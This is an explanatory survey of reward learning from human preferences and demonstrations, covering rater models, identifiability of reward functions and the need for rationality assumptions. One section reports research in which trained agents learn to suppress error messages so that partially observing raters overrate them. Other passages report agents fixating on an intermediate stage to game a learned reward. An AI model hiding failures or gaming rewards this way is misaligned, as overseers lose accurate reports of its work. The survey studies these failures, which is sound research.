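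The average loss on answers held back for testing was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability the models gave to a rater's actual answer was about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret describes people's answers better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Partial return falls short because, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

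With about 180 answers or more, the van learned to drive almost perfectly under both the regret and partial return models, but with fewer answers the regret model succeeded more often. These results favour partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help that model. Without that batch, the van trained with partial return drove worse than one moving at random.

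The participants had just learned the reward function, so the experiment shows how people express an aim they have been taught. People may be less clear about their own values. The regret model also requires raters to recognise the best available behaviour, which is harder to do in more difficult tasks.

### Raters who imagine the rest

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. In this model, raters need to understand where the behaviour they are judging leads, without having to know what the best behaviour would be.

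Kim and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models that reason step by step. Suppose a rater compares two unfinished solutions to a mathematics problem. Neither has received any reward yet, but the rater can imagine how each will continue and prefer the one she expects to succeed. A more pessimistic rater might imagine a different continuation and pick the other. A rater's choice therefore depends on her beliefs about the system as well as on what she wants from it.

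One training method scores an output by its regret and accounts for how the system that wrote it tends to continue. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers, a small language model trained this way won 36.6% of comparisons after correction for answer length, compared with 23.9% for direct preference optimisation. A rival method, based on people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, reached 34.7%. Much of the gain therefore does not depend on assuming that raters judge outputs by regret.

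In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the ends off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 of these pairs to the training data raised the accuracy of direct preference optimisation on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7%. The accuracy of their own method barely changed from about 80%, which suggests that it already favoured finished solutions. These experiments show that the method trains language models well, but they used preferences generated by models or correctness checks. For the claim that human raters imagine continuations, Kim and colleagues rely on earlier psychological research.

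### Mistaking a step toward the goal for the goal

The long-run value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from that point on. Confusing this value with reward can make a system pursue a means to an end as an end in itself.

An assistant makes this mistake if it takes the commuter's concern for her health to be a love of scenery. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how learning from comparisons can produce it. They assume that people score a clip by adding its rewards to the long-run value of the situation in which it ends. A learner that assumes partial return expects people to count only the rewards within the clip. If it attaches rewards to situations and has unlimited comparisons of single moves from the same starting point, it learns each situation's long-run value, plus a constant, instead of its reward.

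An agent can do very badly by the true reward function if the learned one rewards an intermediate stage because raters liked to see the agent get there. Suppose an agent waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, passes through a halfway stage with a reward of −1, and then receives 20 at the goal before starting again. Each round takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 19. If the learned reward function gives the halfway stage +1 instead of −1, the agent can get 1 on every step by staying there, but only 21 from a full round of 102 steps. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 on every step.

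Marklund and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent reached the top of the ladder and stayed there. Their theorem about severe failure covers only a three-situation example like the one above, and they expect the problem mainly where the goal is hard to revisit but a stage on the way to it is easy to revisit.

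This need not contradict the finding that mistaking regret for reward does little harm, because one learner scores steps and the other scores situations. When steps are scored, waiting at the halfway stage counts as a mistake because the agent could have moved on. An agent scored on its situation can instead collect the same score repeatedly by staying there.

One remedy, which Van Roy describes, is to include long-run value in the model of the rater and learn it from the comparisons along with the reward. Another is to show raters whole courses of behaviour instead of fragments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this to reduce errors from a wrong model of the rater. If the commuter compares two complete trips from her home to her office, she doesn't have to imagine what happens next. When both trips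 start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, partial return and regret make the same predictions.

### Values or surface features

A rater's choices may leave her reasons unclear even if she judges complete outputs and makes no mistakes. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests which reasons language models infer from a person's choices. It first ties a value to a surface feature. For example, a user always prefers options that avoid harm and use formal language to options that promote justice and use informal language, so either the value or the style could explain every choice. The test question then separates the two by offering one option that promotes justice in formal language and another that avoids harm in informal language. A model that has inferred the value should predict that the user will pick the second.

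The researchers combined 11 values with 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as fairly trivial, and set the choices in areas such as healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and one test question, which had one option that matched the value and one that matched the surface feature. Across nine models and about 105,000 responses, the models chose the option that matched the value 30% of the time and the one that matched the surface feature 70% of the time. All nine models chose the value option less often than the 50% expected from guessing, with rates from 23% to 40%.

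Each example fits both explanations equally well, so the examples cannot show which one is right, and 40 of them helped no more than 5. The score therefore measures which explanation the models use by default. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value is not always reasonable, since some users may care about formal language. The result is harder to excuse when they explicitly told the models to go by the value, which raised the average only to 33%. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have difficulty working out the value from the choices.

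The models only read these choices in a prompt, so the benchmark does not show what training on comparisons would teach them. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also older than those in use in late 2026. But the ambiguity exists in any set of comparisons where a value and a surface feature always occur together. Designers can remove it by asking raters questions like those in the test, but only for features they have thought to separate.

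## What unlimited data of each kind can and cannot determine

More data reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot separate two explanations that fit equally well, as in the Deep Value Benchmark. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data of each common kind.

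### When two reward functions are indistinguishable

Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce in the long run, such as how often she would take each route. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). However long the assistant watches the commuter, it can only narrow her reward function down to the set of functions indistinguishable from it. If that set has only one member, her reward function is identifiable.

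The rule f contains a complete model of how the person chooses. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows this model, including β and how heavily she discounts the future, and that she follows it exactly. They acknowledge that real people rarely do. All the results below depend on this assumption and would differ under another model of choice.

Let g(R) be what the assistant has to work out from the reward function R, such as the best route. Ambiguity about R is harmless if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same g. For example, the assistant does not need to know whether the commuter loves trees or hates traffic until the city opens a busy road lined with trees, because the two explanations can then favour different routes.

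### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose the commuter's discount is 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the park as a single place that she enters on one step and leaves on the next. Now take her true reward function, add 9 for entering the park and subtract 10 for leaving it. She leaves one step after she enters, so at the moment of entering, the 10 counts as 9 and the two changes cancel. Every trip from home to the office has the same return as before. (If crossing the park takes several steps, subtracting 1 for each step inside it keeps the balance.)

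The altered function describes someone who is delighted to arrive in the park and miserable to leave it, while the true function may describe someone who feels neither. Both predict the same route choices, so no record of her morning routes could show which is right.

This kind of change is called potential shaping. Its general form is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before a step, a is the action, s′ is the situation after it and γ is the discount. The potential Φ can be any function that gives a number to each situation. In the example it is 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else.

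Behaviour cannot reveal potential shaping because it only shows how a person compares the actions available in one place. In the model Rawat and Rust describe, the logarithm of the odds of one action over another equals the difference between their long-run values. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in the park by the same 10 points, so the differences and the odds stay the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much behaviour leaves undetermined. If a map has 100 junctions with three roads leaving each, the assistant has 300 rewards to find. The probabilities of taking the three roads at a junction add up to 1, so each junction supplies only two independent numbers, or 200 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each junction, which correspond to the long-run value of being there. The assistant therefore cannot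 use behaviour alone to distinguish what the commuter enjoys now from what she expects to enjoy later.

Comparisons of single steps can separate the two reward functions. Suppose the true reward is −1 both for a step into the park and for a step along the main road. A rater who adds up the rewards in each clip will choose each step half the time. Under the altered function the step into the park is worth 8, and with β = 1 she would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. This only works if raters add up rewards. Shaping does not change how far an action falls short of the best one, so a rater who judges by regret would give the same answers under both functions.

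### What each kind of data leaves open

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. A fragment is a clip that can start and end anywhere and be as short as one step. G is the return of a whole course of behaviour, E is an average over the situations that may follow an action, c is any positive number, k is any constant, and Φ and Ψ are any functions of the situation. The last column concerns the environment in which the data were collected.

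| Data | What remains open, in words | In symbols | Always enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation | E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the optimal actions | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action | E[R′] = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] | Yes |
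| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing about steps that can happen | R′ = R | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point | G′ = G − k | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero | R′ = cR, or any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero | No |
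| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses | At least the scale and the shaping in the fourth row; the full extent is unknown | G′ = cG − k, and possibly more | No |

In every row, the data also leave the rewards for steps that can never happen undetermined. If all the data start from the commuter's home, the rewards for places she cannot reach from there are undetermined too.

The first row relies on the extra assumption that the person sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so an action she never takes must be worse. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption to rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere.

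In the third row, noisy comparisons of fragments fix even the zero point of the reward scale because the theorem allows raters to compare a single step with an empty clip in which nothing happens. If all the clips have the same length, the comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, as in the earlier grid example. The result also assumes a known β, without which the comparisons cannot determine the scale of the reward.

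If someone follows the formula both when she travels and when she answers, her comparisons of whole trips reveal everything that watching her in the same environment would reveal, and more. Suppose the park gate is sometimes locked. Her behaviour depends only on the average value of heading for the park, over mornings when the gate is open and mornings when it is locked. As a rater, she can compare a trip on which the gate was open with one on which it was locked. With unlimited data, the only reason to watch people as well as ask them is therefore doubt about their answers.

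### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons determine more than noiseless ones because error rates carry information about how strong a preference is. Suppose the commuter likes going through the open park best, then taking the main road, then finding the park gate locked and having to turn back. This ordering is ordinal information, while cardinal information also includes how much she prefers each option to the next.

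The assistant needs cardinal information when chance is involved. Suppose the main road scores 0, the open park scores 2, and the gate is locked on one morning in four. If a locked gate scores −2, heading for the park averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the commuter should go that way. If a locked gate scores −10, the average is −1, so she should take the main road. A commuter who never makes a mistake would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases. With β = 1, a commuter who makes random mistakes would choose the locked gate over the main road in about 12 answers out of 100 in the first case, and in about one out of 22,000 in the second.

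A commuter who makes no mistakes could still supply the missing information if the assistant asked her to choose between gambles, such as the main road for certain or the park with a one-in-four chance of a locked gate. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such choices determines the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is enough to find the best policy.

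Inferring the strength of a preference from error rates is difficult in practice because it requires many answers to the same question and errors that follow the assumed formula. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets usually compare any two answers only once. They also note that people would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the two improvements count as about equally important under the Bradley–Terry model. In the commuter's case, telling a score of −10 from one of −20 would mean distinguishing an error rate of one in 22,000 answers from one in 485 million.

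Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the language model a developer would prefer. A model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one request may lose to another on two requests where only the style differs. The comparisons record that the second model won two to one, but not that the first model's win matters more.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. On judgements held back for testing, a model trained on these amounts had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on ordinary comparisons. The amounts therefore contain information that the comparisons lack, although the test favours the model trained on the same kind of number. The raters did not actually pay,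 so the amounts show only what people say an improvement is worth to them.

Whitfill and Slocum offer another, weaker argument against the Bradley–Terry model. They note that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than the model's bell-shaped noise distribution would. But the model describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, while the amounts come from thousands of different pairs, which may differ in importance in any way.

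*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that what comparisons can determine depends heavily on the model of noise. It proves that if the noise can vary from one answer to another, comparisons cannot determine the scale of the scores, because doubling every average score and every noise level changes no choice probability. Two additional "anchor" questions, each about whether a single answer clears a fixed threshold, are enough to recover both the scores and the noise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) likewise concludes that even modest cardinal signals can greatly reduce the loss from relying on comparisons, but it does not settle how to design signals that track what people really want.

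### Using the reward function somewhere else

The ambiguity does most damage in new situations, which are the main reason to learn a reward function instead of copying a policy.

Suppose that in spring, with the gate locked on one morning in four, the commuter heads for the park 73% of the time. With β = 1 and the main road at 0, heading for the park must be worth 1 on average. That gives one equation with two unknowns:

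0.75 × (reward if open) + 0.25 × (reward if locked) = 1.

Rewards of 2 for an open gate and −2 for a locked one fit her spring behaviour perfectly, and so do 1 and 1, or 0 and 4. In winter, when the gate is locked on three mornings in four, the first pair puts the value of heading for the park at −1, the second at 1 and the third at 3. For any other winter value, however extreme, there is a pair of rewards that gives that value and still fits her spring behaviour. For example, rewards of 51.5 and −150.5 put the winter value at −100.

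Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any action whose possible results have different probabilities in the old and new environments, and for any number, some reward function fits the person's behaviour in the old environment and gives that action exactly that average reward in the new one. A single reward function can do this for all such actions at once. Behaviour in the old environment therefore gives no guarantee about what an agent acting on the learned reward function will do in the new one. Tests of Google's route model would not have exposed the problem, because the test trips came from the same roads as the training trips.

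The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the result of an action. If the reward may depend only on the situation and the action, the assistant can no longer raise the reward for an open gate and lower it for a locked one. But potential shaping is still possible, and its effect can change with the environment. Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid the problem by fixing the reward for each result separately. They fail only when the new environment allows a step that was impossible in the old one.

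### Several environments, several sources

Observing the commuter in winter as well would add a second equation. If she heads for the park on 27% of winter mornings, the park's winter value is −1, and the only solution to the two equations is 2 for an open gate and −2 for a locked one.

Skalse and colleagues state that two sources of data together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone if each can rule out some reward function that the other cannot. However, they found that most of the common sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. Adding another kind of data from the same city may therefore help less than adding the same kind of data from a different city.

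A second environment can also expose potential shaping, which stays hidden only if it cancels out in both. Suppose another commuter has the same reward function but cares less about the future, with a discount of 0.5. For her, the 9 added for entering the park and the 10 deducted for leaving it no longer cancel and leave a net gain of 9 − 5 = 4. She would therefore choose the park more often under the altered function than under the true one.

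Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of when it does. With N situations there are 2N unknown long-run values, N in each environment. Both sets of behaviour must imply the same rewards, which gives linear equations connecting these values. Behaviour can never reveal a constant added to every reward, so the reward function is determined up to that constant exactly when the equations have rank 2N − 1, one less than the number of unknowns.

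Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of observed people or environments is enough to determine the full reward function. For example, the learner cannot infer the commuter's preference for dry mornings, because nothing she does affects the weather. Missing this preference does no harm while the assistant only chooses routes, but it would matter if she asked for help choosing a city to live in.

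These theorems also assume that the people observed share one reward function. This assumption is reasonable for an expert who performs the same task on two machines. It is less safe for two commuters who discount the future differently, because they may well want different things too.

With limited data, passing the exact test does not guarantee that the learned reward function will be reliable in other environments. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two environments that pass the test, although the person's actions have no effect in the first and almost none in the second. She acts almost at random in both, so her behaviour is nearly uninformative. A reward function with the opposite sign, which values everything she dislikes, fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly, but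 an agent using it performs badly in a third environment where actions do matter. They replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are, and show that a large enough difference makes the learned reward function reliable elsewhere.

The learner may be able to choose the environments in which it observes the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where changing the environment takes little effort and collecting a demonstration takes a lot, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. The method first tries each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the one in which it expects the person's behaviour to reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well. It learned equally useful reward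 functions from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. An assistant that can't change the city's roads could still give extra weight to mornings when roadworks or a closed gate change the commuter's options.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The results for comparisons assume that raters see everything relevant in both options, but a person who judges an AI agent's work often sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and compares the returns she expects.

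If developers train on a rater's answers as though she had seen everything, the system learns to produce behaviour that looks good to her. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If she rarely suspects hiding, the agent scores highest by suppressing errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater tends to take silence to mean that the agent skipped the task. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by printing a long log, which she would rather not have.

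Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true return so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur when training produces a policy that looks best to the rater but the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

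If the developers know about the rater's limited view and model her beliefs correctly, they no longer rely on a mistaken assumption, but they may still lack information they need. When the second program installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, her answers fix only the average of their returns. She would give the same answers if the returns were 5 for normal logging and 1 for suppressed errors as she would if they were −4 and 10. An agent trained on the second pair would hide errors whenever it could.

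In general, the rater's answers are consistent with any change to the returns that some step-by-step reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees. This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping, which changes the rewards along the way but not the ranking of policies. A change to the returns themselves can alter which policy is best.

Sometimes the rater's answers and a correct model of her beliefs are enough to determine the returns up to a constant, as in the example with the long log. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with simulated raters. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory left more than one policy possible in that case.

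Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly, but when no ambiguity remains, small errors in modelling them cause only small errors in the inferred returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a related chain of errors, in which a wrong model of the environment leads to wrong beliefs, which lead to a wrong reward function. Finding out what raters believe is harder, and Lang and colleagues expect that in complex environments people form no belief about most of what is happening.

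### Choosing among the survivors

Even good data will often fit several reward functions, and the assistant still has to recommend a route. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one, without estimating how bad the result could be.

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and the survivors are those compatible with all of it. For each option x, the assistant finds the survivor under which x would lose most compared with the best choice, and then picks the x for which this loss is lowest:

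x* = the x that minimises the maximum, over all surviving R, of loss(R, x).

Suppose that the assistant has seen only the commuter's spring behaviour and that just three pairs of rewards remain possible, which put the winter value of the park at −1, 1 and 3. If it recommends the park and the true value is −1, she loses 1 compared with the main road. If it recommends the main road and the true value is 3, she loses 3. The park is therefore the robust choice. An assistant that arbitrarily picked the first pair would recommend the main road, with no sign that this was the riskier choice.

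The remaining worst-case loss, here 1, measures how much this decision could still lose because of what the data leave undetermined. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback. Skalse and colleagues classify ambiguity only as harmless or harmful, whereas this number lets a designer accept a small risk or collect more data when the risk is large. The method's usefulness depends on how tightly the surviving rewards are limited. If the assistant also has to allow for a winter value of −100, that worst case determines its choice, and it will recommend the main road.

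Another approach is to add assumptions until few candidates are left. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers people whose rewards may change over time, and looks for the reward function that explains their behaviour with the fewest changes or the fewest features. Such assumptions can be sensible. For example, one of the three pairs requires the commuter to enjoy finding the gate locked, which hardly anyone would believe. But the data cannot confirm the assumption used to choose between the candidates, and the simplest explanation of a person's choices may not be the true one.

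The robust method protects the commuter against ambiguity only if the data have not ruled out her true reward function. Suppose she takes the main road out of habit, but the assistant treats all her mistakes as random. A long enough record will then rule out her true reward function, and the assistant will become more certain of a wrong answer as it observes more mornings. Villin and colleagues show that when a demonstrator departs from their model, the extra error in their method is proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal. The assistant cannot use that result as a safeguard, because it would need to know the size of the shortfall, which it cannot calculate without already knowing what she wants.

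## Why values cannot be inferred without assumptions about rationality

If the assistant knew how the commuter errs, it could correct for her errors. It might try to learn both her errors and her reward function from the same record of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work without further assumptions, however long the record.

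### The argument

Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that behaviour has two sources. A person has a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

π = p(R).

Even an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, still has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function without seeing either one.

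The next premise is that any reward function R fits any policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs π. The ambiguities in the previous section arose even though the learner knew the planner, but observing the person in a second environment could often remove them. That does not help here, because the planner can output whatever the person does in the second environment too.

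Acting without knowing the reward function can lead to large losses. Suppose each of two routes has a reward between −1 and 1. Whichever one is recommended, the commuter could get as much as 2 less reward than the other would give. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

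When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Suppose the commuter takes the main road on weekdays and goes through the park when she works on a Saturday. A friend might say she always likes the park better but follows habit during the week. The table compares this reading with four others that predict the same trips.

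| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant acting on it would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | The park, every day | The best route on Saturdays, habit on weekdays | The park every day |
| Indifferent | Nothing (every reward is zero) | Follows her timetable whatever the rewards | Any route |
| Greedy | 1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | The highest immediate reward | Whatever she does already |
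| Anti-greedy | −1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | The lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does already |
| The friend's, reversed | To avoid the park, every day | The worst route on Saturdays, habit on weekdays | The main road every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy readings degenerate. Adding a few symbols to a program that outputs the commuter's policy is enough to produce any of them. Applying any reading's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no reading can be much shorter than the policy, and the degenerate readings are always among the simplest. The reversed reading is about as simple as the friend's, since "pick the worst" is no longer than "pick the best".

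The last premise is that the friend's reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and even one person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann present this premise as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

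If they are right, choosing between the readings requires more than behaviour and simplicity. It requires what they call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations alone. One example is the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which counts against the reversed reading. Watching more of the commuter's trips could not refute this assumption, because all five readings predict the same trips.

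### Could simplicity be enough after all?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the friend's reading, which would make that reading the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and they acknowledge that what counts as reasonable is an open problem. But to design a language that favours the friend's reading, someone would already have to know that this reading is right, so the normative assumption would be part of the language.

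Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent reading is still only slightly more complex than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate readings, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a commuter is indifferent on weekdays and greedy on Saturdays.

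The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The friend's reading is complicated, but so is the commuter's behaviour, so the reading should be compared with the shortest program that produces that behaviour. If her brain contains something like a liking for the park and a habit that overrides it, the shortest program may represent both. The friend's reading would then be about as simple as any, and the degenerate readings, which must include the same program, would be slightly longer. Physicists seem to separate laws of nature from initial conditions in a similar way, even though an empty early universe and a "law" that lists every later event would fit the same observations.

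One reply is that the friend's interpretation contains information that a record of behaviour lacks, namely how far each trip falls short of what the commuter wants. Adding this information makes the program longer unless a simple rule can extract it from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, but one may still exist.

Even if a preference for simplicity did lead to the friend's reading, it would not rule out the reversed one, which is about equally simple and would have the assistant do the opposite. The dispute over the conjecture is therefore about how much the assistant has to assume. At best, it only has to assume that people tend to pursue what they want rather than avoid it, and at worst it needs a detailed theory of human bias.

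### Looking inside, and reading other people

The theorem covers only what a person does, including what she says. How she reaches a decision might reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand while her opponent, Bob, bets confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and the cards decide the winner. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems sure of himself. Both motives lead her to call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

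If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But reading the code works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. An observer of a human brain would need further assumptions to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

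In practice, Alice's friends would soon work out what she wants by watching her on other occasions, and people often agree in such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Designers could copy these assumptions, but agreement does not show that they are correct. A system that tries to infer them from how people judge one another faces the same problem, because those judgements are behaviour too.

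### Do comparisons escape?

An answer to a comparison question is also behaviour, so the same argument applies. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, because the two changes cancel. A rater who tends to pick what she thinks is better therefore gives the same answers as one with the opposite tastes who tends to pick what she thinks is worse. Developers rule out the second rater by making the normative assumption that β is positive, meaning that raters usually pick what they think is better.

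The assumption behind pairwise comparisons is probably safer than those behind IRL. To learn from years of the commuter's trips, the assistant has to make assumptions about which routes she considered, what she believed about them and how much she cared about her future health. A comparison requires assumptions about only one short act, in which she sees both options and is presumably trying to answer the question. Designers can also test raters on questions whose answers the designers already know, as Knox and colleagues did by teaching participants the rewards in the delivery game.

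But a rater can try to answer well and still make systematic errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a famous example. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be more probable than the second. Asking more people does not cancel out an error that most of them share. A rater may also want to finish quickly or please the person asking, and the commuter gives up nothing by saying "the park", whereas walking through it takes her time.

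The assumption behind comparisons is therefore less likely to get the direction of a preference wrong, because few raters would deliberately pick what they think is worse. But it does not prevent errors that raters share. The assistant also has to assume that what she says about two routes on a screen reflects what she wants from her mornings.

Horter and colleagues try to reduce the effect of shared errors by giving each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the answer's weight is

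β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. They simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two test sets, a model trained with a fixed β of 1 gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted weights and 42.4% for the same model before this training.

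The method worked only for biases that the judging model could recognise. For some biases, the model's verdicts tended to be wrong, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse the verdicts. Those labels supplied a normative assumption about which answers were biased. Researchers can write such labels for puzzles like Linda's, but nobody has a correct answer for how much the commuter should care about trees. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model discounts what people say they prefer.

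### When the assumption is wrong

In a 2017 essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans describe how IRL goes wrong when its model of a person does not match how she chooses. The model may be wrong about what she could do, what she knew or what she was planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting her password, the learner may infer that she intends to keep resetting it.

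Delay can be just as misleading. In one of their simulations, a person has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do the task immediately or not at all. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes is very confident that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finally does it, the learner explains all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to its starting point.

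A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). Because someone like this can sincerely plan to work next week and put it off when the day comes, the second learner never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the work.

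Testing a learner's predictions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of those days. A learner that correctly infers she has a goal can predict less accurately if it gets a few details of her plan wrong.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but he may be in denial about the risks or believe that he would relapse anyway. They conclude that even unlimited data from such situations would not enable standard IRL to identify his true values.

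### Modelling the biases or learning them

One way to supply the missing assumption is to build likely biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. Their model allows for people who do not discount at all and for two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one does not foresee that she will change her mind, so she heads for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. A sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

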